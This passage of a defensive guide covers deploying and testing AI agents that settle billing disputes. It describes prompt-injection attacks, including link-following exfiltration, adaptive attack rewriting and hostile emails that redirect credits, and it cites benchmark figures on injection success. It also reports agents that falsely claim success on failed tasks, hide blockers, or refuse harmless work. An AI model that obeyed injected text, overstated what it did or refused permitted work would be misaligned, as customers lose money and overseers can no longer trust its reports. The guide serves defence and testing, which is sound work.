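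Vendors have mostly worked on limiting how agents can send data out. In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests. Injected text can still distort an answer, but it has fewer ways to send data out. Willison likes that ordinary code enforces the limit, but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. Rules enforced by code can also have gaps. Claude's chat product could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. A researcher used the permission to follow links from opened pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had removed that permission by July 2026.

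### What filters and training can add

Filters look for injected instructions in incoming text, and training teaches the model to resist them. Both let the agent keep all its tools and change its plan as it goes, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 20 emails has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, so a good filter might stop all 20 copies of one message, but an attacker who rewrites the message after each failure will do better than the formula suggests.

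In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) automated that rewriting and tested it on ten defences. One filter that had blocked every attack in a standard test on GPT-4o-mini let through 28% of the rewritten attacks. Some designs that restrict the agent's actions resisted the attacks better. Attacks also succeeded far more often when the user's request let the outside text choose the action (such as "do whatever this email asks") than when the request specified the action (such as "check whether this email reports a duplicate charge").

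Results from recent models strengthen the case for training. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether an action can proceed without asking the user. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any such check could recognise a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine step. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack in one of the benchmarks used by Peters-Gill and colleagues, even without CaMeL. They warn that this does not show immunity, since attacks succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition.

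A more cautious model can also refuse harmless work. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in that benchmark, possibly because it recognised a test built around attacks. A firm should measure refusals on its own disputes before it assumes that a more resistant model has no drawbacks.

Filters and training are worth having on both forms of AI. They stop copied and careless attacks, alert staff to attempted attacks, and may catch a tampered draft that a fixed plan would let through. But they shouldn't be the only safeguard preventing a stranger's email from triggering a payment. If billing's limits and a fixed plan already cap the damage, a filter that misses one attack in twenty is a useful addition.

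### Two patterns for the dispute agent

The dispute agent must both read customers' emails and pay credits. For routine disputes, the firm can combine a quarantined reader with a fixed plan.

1. Ordinary code matches the sender's address to an account and lists that account's invoices.
2. A model without tools reads the email and any attachments. It fills in a form with two fields, the type of complaint (duplicate charge, wrong price, cancelled service or other) and one invoice from the list.
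3. Code picks the plan for that type of complaint. For a duplicate charge, the plan is to compare the invoice with the others on the account, credit the duplicate if there is one, and send the standard letter.
4. Billing applies its own limits before it posts the credit.

The customer who was charged $90 twice gets her money without waiting for a representative. If she claims $900, the credit stays the same, because the form has no field for an amount and the credit comes from the invoices. If the email asks for another customer's account history, the reader has no tool to fetch it, and the form has no field for it. Someone who forges her address can at most trigger a credit she is owed, on her own account.

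An attacker can only choose among the form's possible versions. If the account has 24 invoices, there are 4 × 24 = 96 versions, or about 6.6 bits of information. FIDES's strictest policy would still refuse the credit, because an untrusted email led to it. The firm has to decide that 96 harmless possibilities are acceptable, and it can do so only because each one leads to a check against the invoices. A free-text "notes" field might be convenient for the next step, but it would remove this limit by letting an attacker add arbitrary text.

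Disputes marked "other" go to the agent that can follow evidence across systems. The agent drafts the credit and the reply, and a representative posts the credit and sends the reply, so the agent has only properties A and B. The representative's screen should show the drafts as plain text, with the invoice amount next to the amount the customer claims.

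## Testing whether the agent does the work correctly

An agent can stay within its permissions and still credit the wrong invoice. The firm needs to find out how often that happens before the agent handles real customers' money.

Reading an agent's replies is not enough to tell whether it did the work correctly. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed a simulated customer's $15.50 payment, awarded 155 loyalty points and reported the points correctly. The customer then pressed for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had never returned. The agent wrongly said it had made up its earlier result, and a few messages later it ran the whole checkout again. It had performed every required operation in the right order, and its reply gave the right number of points for one purchase. Only the customer's balance of 310 points showed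 that the checkout had run twice.

The check that found this error used *end-state grading*, which means judging an agent by the data it leaves in the systems rather than by its own report of what it did.

### How to build the test

**The firm's closed disputes are the best source of test cases**, because they contain the missing invoice numbers and muddled accounts that invented examples tend to leave out. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseClawBench*, turned an archive of real workplace sessions into 852 repeatable tasks, each with a rewritten request and the files it needed. They don't publish the tasks, because the sessions contain a company's internal material.

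Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, avoided that problem by copying only the structure of customers' workflows and inventing the data. Both work at Zapier, whose software connects business applications, and they started from workflows that Zapier's customers had given negative feedback on. The billing firm could likewise start with disputes that its staff settled badly. It should also include cases where no credit is due, such as a customer who paid $90 twice because she has two subscriptions.

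**Tests need resettable copies of the systems.** Every run has to start from the same data, because a credit left over from one run could lead a correct agent to refuse a credit in the next. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) installed 23 real open-source business systems in containers, which are self-contained software packages, and restored them to a fixed starting state before each task. A firm can't install most commercial products this way, so it needs a simulation or a test account from the vendor.

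Simulations reset quickly but omit parts of the real software. Shepard and Salimans simulated 47 applications and kept the required fields and common error messages of the real ones, but not the logins. An agent that passes such a test may still fail when a login token expires halfway through a dispute.

If the agent talks to customers, a second model can play the customer in tests, but that model can make mistakes too. In one trial that Banerjee and colleagues examined, the agent asked for a PIN that the task didn't include. The simulated customer invented one, and the agent tried it 18 times before the trial ran out of time. The agent had already found the order status the customer wanted, but never passed it on.

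**Write positive and negative checks.** A positive check confirms that something required has happened. A *negative check* confirms that something forbidden has not. Shepard and Salimans included negative checks because an agent could otherwise pass by emailing everyone in the company. For the $90 dispute, the firm might write these six:

| Check | Type | Mistake that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The account has exactly one new credit, for $90, on the second March invoice | Positive | A wrong amount, a wrong invoice or a repeated credit |
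| The sent folder has one reply to the customer, and it states $90 | Positive | No reply, or a reply with the wrong amount |
| The case is closed and names the second invoice | Positive | A credit that nobody can trace later |
| No other account has changed | Negative | A credit to someone with a similar name |
| Both March invoices are unchanged | Negative | Deleting the duplicate instead of crediting it |
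| Nobody else has received an email | Negative | A reply copied to the wrong person |

The easiest way to check that no other account has changed is to compare every record before and after the run and fail the agent for any change not on a list of expected changes.

Some mistakes don't change the data. The agent might read another customer's invoices, or guess the right refund without reading the policy. Shepard and Salimans accept missing such mistakes and grade only the final data, so that agents can choose their own route. Banerjee and colleagues also check which operations the agent performed, and count a forbidden attempt even if the tool rejected it. The dispute agent mostly needs checks on the data, plus a few checks of the log for reads that the firm requires or forbids. If the firm prescribed every step, an agent that found a better way would fail the test.

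The checks used to grade an agent also need testing. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) puts each task's checks through three trials before any agent attempts the task. A run that does nothing must fail, a known correct solution must pass, and the same solution with some of its evidence corrupted must fail. The third trial matters most because a check that tests nothing important can pass the first two. Even after these trials, a reviewer who tried to fool the finished grader found six ways to do it.

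The firm also needs to know that each case is solvable. Shepard and Salimans wrote hints that named the operations to use but not the values to enter. With these hints, even small models scored around 80–100%. If the dispute agent fails a case with hints like these, the firm should look for a missing tool or a wrong check before it blames the model.

**Some test cases should be hidden from the developers.** If developers adjust the agent's instructions after every failure, the agent will gradually fit the test cases and may do no better on new ones. Zapier ranks models on private tasks for this reason. The billing firm could develop the agent on 200 past disputes and test it on another 100 that the developers never see (illustrative figures).

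A hundred test cases are enough to estimate a rough success rate, with a margin of error of about six percentage points if the agent passes 90, but not to rule out a rare, expensive mistake. An error that never occurs in 100 independent tests could still have a true rate of 3%, because an error that frequent has about a 5% chance of not appearing (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 1,000 disputes a month, that rate would produce about 30 errors. A limit in the billing system protects against such mistakes better than a bigger test does.

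**The embedded assistant** needs a simpler environment, with one system to copy and one output, the draft. The negative check confirms that nothing else in the case has changed. The draft is harder to grade than a number in a database. Code can confirm that names and dates match the case, but deciding whether the draft wrongly admits to a double charge takes judgment. A second model can do some of this judging against written criteria. In CRM-Agent-Bench, the judging model must quote the words that support each verdict, and software confirms that the quotation is real. The judging model can't overrule a check on the data.

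### Zapier's Meridian task

A few checks can cover a lot of work, as in a sample task from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. An employee tells the agent that the company has just closed the Meridian Corp Platform Deal. The agent has to mark the deal as won, notify the right team under the company's routing policy, confirm the customer's tier, convert currencies if needed and look for open support escalations.

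1. Customer records contain three similar deals, for Meridian Corp (€120,000), Meridian Solutions ($150,000) and Meridian Corporation ($95,000).
2. A spreadsheet lists two exchange rates, 1.10 from 10 January and 1.30 from 25 January. The newer one applies, so the deal is worth €120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000. The old rate would give $132,000.
3. The customer's tier is Mid-Market in a December entry and Enterprise in a January one. Again, the newer entry is correct.
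4. The routing policy is in an email that the agent has to find. News of Enterprise deals goes to the executive team, and also to support escalation if the account has an open case rated Critical or High.
5. There is such a case, but it is on the parent company's account, so an agent that looks only at Meridian Corp will miss it.

| Check on the final data | Mistake that fails it |
|---|---|
| Meridian Corp's deal is marked as won | Updating a similar deal instead |
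| The executive team has an email with the deal, $156,000 and "Enterprise" | Using the old exchange rate or the old tier |
| Support escalation has an email with the same details | Missing the parent company's case |
| The vice-president of sales has no notice | Using the old tier |
| The small-business team has no notice | Using a similar account's tier |
| The general sales team has no notice | Guessing the obvious recipient |

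The agent passes only if all six hold. Most of the steps have no check of their own, but a mistake in any of them leads to a wrong record, a wrong figure or a wrong recipient.

An agent that marked all three Meridian deals as won would still pass all six checks, because none of them confirms that the other two deals stayed open. Comparing all records before and after would reveal the error.

### Results for agents in one application

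CRM-Agent-Bench is the closest evidence on an AI that acts inside one application. Banerjee and colleagues at Salesforce tested 16 models on 555 tasks in simulated customer-records systems, across nine areas of business such as retail and travel. The agents could change records, so their work is harder than that of the invented firm's assistant, which writes drafts.

Strict success rates, which require every check to pass, ranged from 64.32% to 83.60%. The top eight models scored within three points of one another, but their costs varied widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first and cost $16.12 for the whole set, while Claude Opus 5 came second and cost $191.00.

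Customer support was by far the hardest area, with the models averaging 56.35%, compared with 77.15% in travel, the next hardest. Muse Glimmer 30B scored highest in support, at 68%, but ranked only twelfth overall. A firm that chooses a model by overall ranking could easily pick the wrong one for billing disputes, so it should test the leading few on its own cases.

On 165 of the tasks, some checks are negative, meaning they forbid an action such as changing a protected record. The agents passed all the negative checks in 91.2% of trials on these tasks, but passed every check in only 66.8%. On tasks with no negative checks, they passed every check in 82.1% of trials. In nearly three-quarters of the failed trials on the 165 tasks, the agent broke no prohibition, so the usual problem was permitted work left undone. For example, a dispute agent might correctly refuse a credit that the policy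 doesn't allow, but never tell the customer.

A high score on negative checks can be a sign of a weak agent. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest compliance, at 95.2%, but ranked fourteenth in strict success and made the fewest tool calls, about two per task. A vendor that advertises how rarely its agent breaks rules should also have to report how much work the agent completes.

### Side effects that the agent can't see

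Business systems often change records by themselves. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ServiceNow, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows that run automatically when their conditions are met.

In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose clearance is high enough for both. The first assignment gives the employee more than three items, which triggers a workflow that lowers the employee's clearance. That change triggers a second workflow, which removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the employee now has. The agent receives a success message for each assignment and no sign that anything is wrong.

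On 50 tasks of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal 32% of the time, but only 4% of the time (two tasks) without violating a constraint. When it could also see a log of every change in the database, the two figures rose to 58% and 30%, and the cost per task increased from $1.79 to $3.60. Without the log, none of the four models had a violation-free success rate above 8%. These models date from 2025 and newer ones would probably score higher, but even a much better model would have to guess at rules it isn't shown.

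An agent's correct action can trigger an automatic rule that harms the customer. An assistant that only writes drafts triggers few such rules. Suppose the firm's billing system stops automatic renewal on any account that receives three credits in a year. The $90 credit is correct, but it is the customer's third, so her service ends at the next renewal. A test would miss this if it ran on a simplified copy of billing or graded the data one second after the credit posted. The firm should copy its automatic rules into the test systems and let scheduled jobs run before grading. It could also have the billing connector return every change that a credit caused, so that the agent can refer the case to a person.

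### Results for agents that work across applications

AutomationBench is the main test of work across several applications. When Shepard and Salimans published it in April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. By December, the best scores Zapier listed for the six business areas ranged from 43.33% in human resources to 68.00% in both marketing and operations. Billing disputes involve both support, where the best score was 46.00%, and finance, where it was 65.00%.

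The improvement is large, but the scores aren't directly comparable. The December scores are for version 1.0.6, and corrections to tasks or checks can raise scores without any change in the models. The December scores also combine results from the best model and effort setting in each area, so no single agent achieved all six. The April figure is one model's score across all areas.

Shepard and Salimans made tasks in the main set harder if models found them too easy, by adding misleading records and policies that override each other. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which completed 1.5% of the main set, scored 97% on a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions. If the firm's duplicate charges are as simple as those tasks, agents would handle them better than their leaderboard scores indicate.

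Part of the difficulty lies in finding the right tools. In the standard test, the agent searches through about 500 operations. Shepard and Salimans also tried a set of simplified tools, and then a set with only the tools each task needs:

| Tools available | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search across all operations | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Zapier's simplified tools | 12.8% | 2.0% |
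| Only the tools the task needs | 14.3% | 3.8% |

Zapier's shortest list always contained the right tools, whereas the catalogue in Bechard and colleagues' study did not, which limited the agents. A short list helps when it includes every tool the agent needs. This supports giving the dispute agent only five tools, provided the firm tests them on unusual disputes as well as typical ones.

#### Why Artificial Analysis reports higher scores

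Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs Zapier's private tasks but scores them differently. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) divides the checks into objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which already hold at the start and which the agent must not break. The score is the share of objectives completed without breaking any guardrail. The Meridian task has three of each, so four different agents would score as follows:

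| What the agent does | Objectives completed | Guardrails broken | Artificial Analysis | Zapier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0% | Fail |
| Everything except the email to support escalation | 2 of 3 | 0 | 67% | Fail |
| Everything, plus an email to the general sales team | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0% | Fail |
| Everything correctly | 3 of 3 | 0 | 100% | Pass |

Artificial Analysis' scores will usually be higher than Zapier's for the same work because of the second row, so the two aren't comparable. The leading score at the July launch was 48.6%, from Claude Fable 5. By November it was 79.3%, from Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*.

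Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the objectives, about 15 points above its score, because in some tasks it did the work but also broke a guardrail, as in the third row. The gap was wider in July, when Fable 5 completed 73% of objectives and scored 48.6%. Agents have therefore become better both at finishing the work and at leaving other things alone, but a firm that looked only at the 94% would miss a good deal of collateral damage.

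The models with the fewest violations are among the weakest. Gemma 3 27B, a small open model, averaged 0.00 violations per task. Every guardrail is satisfied before the agent starts, so an agent that changes nothing can't break one. The more capable models at the July launch averaged from 0.46 to 1.26 violations per task.

An agent can earn many of the available points on a test while completing few of the tasks. In SaaS-Bench, where nearly all tasks involve at least two applications and most take over 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the points but completed only 4 of the 106 tasks (3.8%). The benchmark's agents clicked through web pages, which is slower than calling tools, and stronger models have appeared since May. But the difference between partial scores and completion matters for any multi-step job. By the firm's three positive checks, a dispute would count as two-thirds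 done if the customer received a credit but no email.

### False reports of success

When agents fail, they often say they have succeeded. In the April results for AutomationBench, this happened in 72% of Opus's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's. Typically, the agent handled some of the items on a list and then wrote a summary as if it had handled them all.

At those rates, a report of success carries little information. Suppose the dispute agent settles 900 of 1,000 disputes correctly and reports success on all 900, but also reports success on 72 of the 100 it gets wrong (the figures are illustrative, except the 72%). Of its 972 reports of success, 900 are true, or about 92.6%. A report of success therefore raises the firm's estimate that a dispute was settled correctly only from 90% to 92.6%.

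Newer models still write convincing replies about work they haven't done. In CRM-Agent-Bench, 6,432 trials included a check on the agent's reply. In 650 of these, the reply passed the check but the agent failed the task. In 508 of those 650 failures, the agent had left out a required operation or performed it too few times.

An agent can also mislead by failing to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in November 2026 the two new models did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests for this. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

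End-state grading can miss this kind of omission. If the refund policy won't open and the agent guesses that the customer qualifies, the final data may still look perfect. The firm can test for this by removing the policy from some test cases and requiring the agent to refer those disputes to a person. In live use, a fixed plan can prevent the most harmful false report by sending the customer's letter only after billing confirms the credit.

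With the embedded assistant, the representative can see whether there is a draft, so it does little harm if the assistant falsely claims to have finished. The equivalent risk is that the assistant writes "I have refunded your $90" in a draft when nobody has issued the refund. Checking drafts for claims about completed actions would catch this error.

### Repeating the runs

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and errors are independent, then:

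12 steps: 0.98¹² ≈ 78%

30 steps: 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

These lengths are realistic. In April, Opus averaged 12.6 steps and 29.8 tool calls per AutomationBench task. But errors aren't independent, and the formula can be much too pessimistic. Wan and colleagues measured how often 19 models completed individual subtasks, then linked 20 subtasks into one long task. After they set aside two groups of tasks that hardly any model could pass, the formula predicted a success rate of 41.4%, but the models achieved 74.4%. One reason is that the long tasks don't check every intermediate step. Another is that a model that handles the early parts of a job tends to handle the later ones. The firm should therefore measure success on whole disputes rather than multiply the success rates of separate steps.

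It should also run each dispute more than once. Wan and colleagues gave every model five attempts at each task. The share of tasks that a model passed at least once ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, but the share it passed all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The second measure matters more for an agent that posts credits, because the agent can't undo its failed attempts and keep only a successful one.

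CRM-Agent-Bench provides a useful sum. Its leader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.53% over three rounds. If every task had the same chance of success and each attempt were independent, it would have passed this share of tasks all three times:

0.8553³ ≈ 62.6%

The agent completed 434 of the 555 tasks (78.2%) without a failure. If failures were independent, about 208 tasks would have had at least one. Only 121 did, with an average of two failures each, so the failures cluster on certain tasks.

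That helps the firm if it can recognise the difficult disputes beforehand. Suppose most of the repeated failures involve promised discounts. The firm can send those disputes to a representative and let the agent settle duplicate charges. If the failures were scattered at random, the firm would have to check every dispute.

An agent's average score can stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. Gemini passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 30 results differed between them. When Banerjee and colleagues changed the model that played the customer, average success for six agents moved by no more than two points, but 6.6% to 13.5% of individual results changed. When they repeated the test with the same simulated customer, 4.9% to 9.6% of results still changed. A firm that tests an agent once before and once after an update could easily mistake this variation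 for an effect of the update.

The firm should first examine the disputes that the agent fails every time, because the test may be at fault. Wan and colleagues found 18 long tasks that none of the 19 models ever passed. The checks for each task required intermediate steps that the instructions didn't mention, but the researchers leave open whether this or the tasks' difficulty caused the failures. A person should try to settle each dispute that the agent always fails, using only what the agent had. If the person also fails the checks, the firm should correct the test case before it changes the agent.

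## Testing whether the limits hold

An agent that settles every test dispute correctly may still be able to read the payroll folder. Those tests wouldn't reveal this, because no honest customer asks the agent to open that folder. To check, the firm has to attempt actions that should fail, using the same resettable copies of its systems as in its other tests.

If an attempt produces nothing, either a limit stopped it or it never reached the limit. When a trainee asks about salaries and the agent finds no answer, the permission filter may have worked, or the search may have missed the file. Each test therefore needs a matching run in which someone entitled to the information asks the same question and gets it. Testers should also record both what the agent attempted and what happened. OpenAI wants incident responders to be able to distinguish unsafe attempts that a control blocked from unauthorised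 effects that went through. The distinction matters in testing too, because an agent that keeps trying to open payroll is a bad sign even if the payroll system blocks it every time.

### Permissions

The firm plants a record in each system containing an invented fact that appears nowhere else. The customer records, for example, might include a fictional customer named Orla Quince who owes $4,317. Because each fact is unique to one system, testers can trace a leak to its source. They then ask the agent the same question while signed in as a trainee, a representative, a team leader and an accountant.

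Software searches for the planted facts in both the answers and the text that the harness put in the model's context. If Orla Quince's debt reached the model's context for a trainee who isn't allowed to see it, the test has failed, even if the answer left it out.

When the dispute agent works overnight under its own identity, testers vary the account instead of the user. While it handles one customer's dispute, the marked records on other accounts should not enter its context.

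### Confidentiality

The dispute agent has to read account histories, but some of the people who write to it aren't entitled to see them. A confidentiality test sends the agent requests such people might make, such as a customer asking when her neighbour last paid or a man asking for his ex-wife's new address. A permission filter won't stop the agent from disclosing a record that it has legitimately opened.

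*CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a benchmark of work in customer-records systems, found "near-zero confidentiality awareness" in every model it tested. Leading agents completed around 58% of tasks that took a single message and around 35% of those that took several. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures don't predict how current ones would perform. They are still a good reason to measure confidentiality separately, because an agent could be useful at its job while having almost no awareness of what information it may share with whom. The test should also run over several messages, since people often rephrase a request after the agent refuses it.

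With the embedded assistant, testers should grade the draft itself, because the firm can't count on every representative being careful enough to delete the ex-wife's address.

### Hostile text

Testers next plant hostile text wherever an outsider could put it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two rules that Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, used to choose such places when it tested the Beam model. Any malicious person had to be able to reach the place reasonably, and the place had to have room for text of any length. The first rule saves the firm work by excluding the refund policy, which only staff can edit. It includes emails, uploaded bank statements and case notes into which staff paste emails. The firm should ignore the second rule, because even a short field such as the name on an account can hold an instruction.

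Each planted text needs a goal that software can check, such as an email to a test address or a change to a marked record. Otherwise the result depends on the grader. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injected instructions, a judging model counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised on average, while an automatic check counted 15.4%.

Some of the planted texts should contain requests unrelated to the dispute, and others should tamper with how the agent handles it, for example by redirecting the $90 credit to a different invoice. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) focuses on tampering, in which the attack alters or adds calls to tools that the task already requires. A firm that tested only for unrelated requests would miss tampering, because crediting an invoice is the agent's job.

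The firm can also test its limits by replacing the model with a short script that requests forbidden operations directly, such as an automatic credit of $201 or a reply to an unknown address. This shows what would happen if an attack took over the model completely. A rule in code should produce the same result each time, so a few requests on either side of each limit reveal more than hundreds of attempts to trick the model.

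### Combinations of tools

Under the firm's policy, the gateway allows replies only to the address on the customer's account. Suppose the firm later gives the agent a sixth tool, for the routine work of updating customers' addresses. The tool is harmless by itself, but a stranger could now ask the agent to replace a customer's address with their own and then ask for the account history. The gateway would allow the reply because it would go to the address on the account.

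To find such cases, testers can list the data each rule relies on and check whether any tool can change it. They can also go through the tools in ordered pairs. Order matters because changing the address is dangerous only if it happens before the agent sends the history. Five tools make 20 ordered pairs, and adding a sixth raises the total to 30. Testers can judge most pairs quickly, but the few that look dangerous need a real run with marked records.

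In a more technical example from OpenAI, an agent with both a shell (a tool that runs commands on a computer) and unrestricted network access can bypass controls placed higher up. An assistant that can only search one application and write a draft has no such combination of tools.

### Revocation

OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token valid in another system, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The firm should test each operation separately.

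Suppose the agent is settling the $90 dispute and holds a billing token that expires at 14:12. At 14:05, testers shut down the harness and present the token to the billing system from another program. If the system accepts it, a thief could use the token for seven minutes after the firm presses its stop button. In a second run, testers revoke the agent's tokens but leave the harness running. They check whether the harness can get a new token, whether each system refuses the old ones, and whether jobs already handed over, such as a queued email, still go ahead. In a third run, they remove the representative from the disputes team partway through, because the agent should lose the access she delegated when she loses her own.

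The four systems may take different amounts of time to respond, and the firm remains exposed until the slowest one does. For the embedded assistant, testers only need to sign the representative out, or change her role, while it is preparing a draft.

### How the number of cases grows

| Test | Embedded assistant | Dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | One system, as each kind of user | Four systems, as each kind of user and under the agent's own identity |
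| Confidentiality | Needed, with the draft as the result | Needed, with emails and credit notes as the result |
| Hostile text | The customer's message and any other field an outsider can fill | Emails, uploads and anything staff copy from them |
| Tool combinations | Only once somebody adds a tool or data source | Needed, and again whenever a connector changes |
| Revocation | Sign-out and role changes in one application | Every system, token and queued job |

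For tests that look for leaks, a rough count is:

cases = kinds of user × sources × outward channels × wordings of the request

Assuming four kinds of user and ten wordings (illustrative figures), the assistant, which has one source and one channel (the draft), needs 4 × 1 × 1 × 10 = 40 cases. The dispute agent has four sources and two channels, so it needs 4 × 4 × 2 × 10 = 320. Adding one kind of user, one source and one channel would raise that to 5 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 750. Replacing the free text on credit notes with a fixed form would remove a channel and cut the 320 cases to 160, so narrowing what the agent can do also reduces the number of tests it needs.

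Benchmarks can generate cases by multiplication in the same way. *Beyond Instruction Override* notes that InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, crosses 17 user tasks with 62 attacks to get 1,054 cases. The paper instead uses an attack designed separately for each task and keeps 90 of 111 cases. A firm can use software to generate the permission cases by multiplication and have people write the hostile texts for the disputes where a mistake would do the most harm.

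### How often injections succeed

An injection success rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker had and the defences in place. Anthropic gives both in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. A system card is a developer's report on testing a model. The defences in the last column are probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, a second check blocks dangerous tool calls.

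| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Success without these defences | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Known attacks, 37 scenarios | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Automated attacker, 40 coding scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Stronger automated attacker, same 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
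| Automated attacker, 14 scenarios using a computer screen | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Attacks on a browser agent, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0 |

Gray Swan drew the known attacks from public competitions and built the set with AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model worked through a computer screen and 0.0% when it used tools, as the dispute agent does. They succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. The comparison is imperfect because the other models may have had extra safeguards.

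The stronger automated attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios even with the probes on, though only 12.80% of its attempts worked. The rate per scenario matters when an attacker can keep sending emails until one works, and the rate per attempt when the attacker gets only one chance.

All of the stronger attacker's successes came on responses from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a separate safety filter flags a request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That doesn't prove Fable 5.1 is immune, since the filter may have passed the hardest cases to the older model. A firm should therefore test the whole product it plans to use, including any model that may stand in for the one named in the contract.

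Developers also report robustness scores for direct attacks, which a user types into the chat. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's scores for that model as 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. The indirect score is the relevant one for the dispute agent, because its attacker writes an email that the agent reads as content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model.

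### What a clean result shows

Suppose testers send the dispute agent 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. The calculation is the same as for rare mistakes in settling disputes. If the tests are independent and the true success rate is 1%, all 300 emails would fail only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% of the time. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same bound. To lower it to 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 tests with no successful attack.

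An attack that works only 1% of the time can still succeed through repetition, just as it can against a filter. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The weak assumption in both calculations is that the tests are independent. If the 300 emails were ten messages sent 30 times each, and the agent treated every copy alike, the firm would in effect have run only ten tests. Ten tests with no successes are consistent with a true rate of up to 26%. The browser test in the table had no successes in 1,100 attempts, but these covered only 110 scenarios. Counting each scenario once gives an upper bound of about 2.7%, and even that applies only to similar scenarios and attacks.

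Repeated attacks on one target aren't independent either. VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 98% by the 20th. Probably some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt. With safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

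### Attackers who adapt

Testing with a fixed set of attacks omits the automated rewriting that Ma and colleagues used to test defences. *AutoPI* (2026) says such a set measures robustness to "a frozen distribution". Published sets also become less useful as developers train models to resist them. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the company trained a model to find new attacks.

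*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared fixed and revised attacks on seven agents and 1,024 browser tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. Some of that increase comes from having more attempts. For GPT-5.5, 64 independent attempts at the original 0.49% rate would produce at least one success about 27% of the time. The attacker succeeded on 65.23% of tasks, so revising the attacks made a large difference.

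The fixed attacks were also a poor guide to which agent was safest. They succeeded at almost the same rate against GPT-5.5 (0.49%) and Kimi K2 (0.59%), but revised attacks succeeded on 95.41% of tasks against Kimi K2. Changing an agent's answer was easier than making it change data. Against GPT-5.5, revised attacks succeeded 81.43% of the time when the goal was a false answer and 28.52% when it was a change in the application. The firm should therefore run the hostile-text test on an embedded assistant too, even though it produces only answers and drafts and can't post credits.

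Tests with adaptive attackers can overstate the risk. Anthropic notes that its automated attacker practises on the scenarios used in the test, whereas real attackers usually don't know how a firm has set up its agent, and they risk being detected each time they try. But anyone can email the dispute agent, and its replies may show a sender how close an attempt came. Sending a standard letter instead of a reply in the agent's own words would reveal less.

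The firm should have testers attack a copy of its systems before launch and again after any change of model or connector. Testers should be able to revise their attacks, with a set number of attempts for each place where an outsider can enter text. Whenever an attack fools the model, they should check what the billing system and the gateway allowed it to do. The firm could accept an agent that testers fool once in 100 attempts if all they can get is a credit the customer was already owed, but not if one success sends a customer's account history to a stranger.

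## Deciding which actions need human approval

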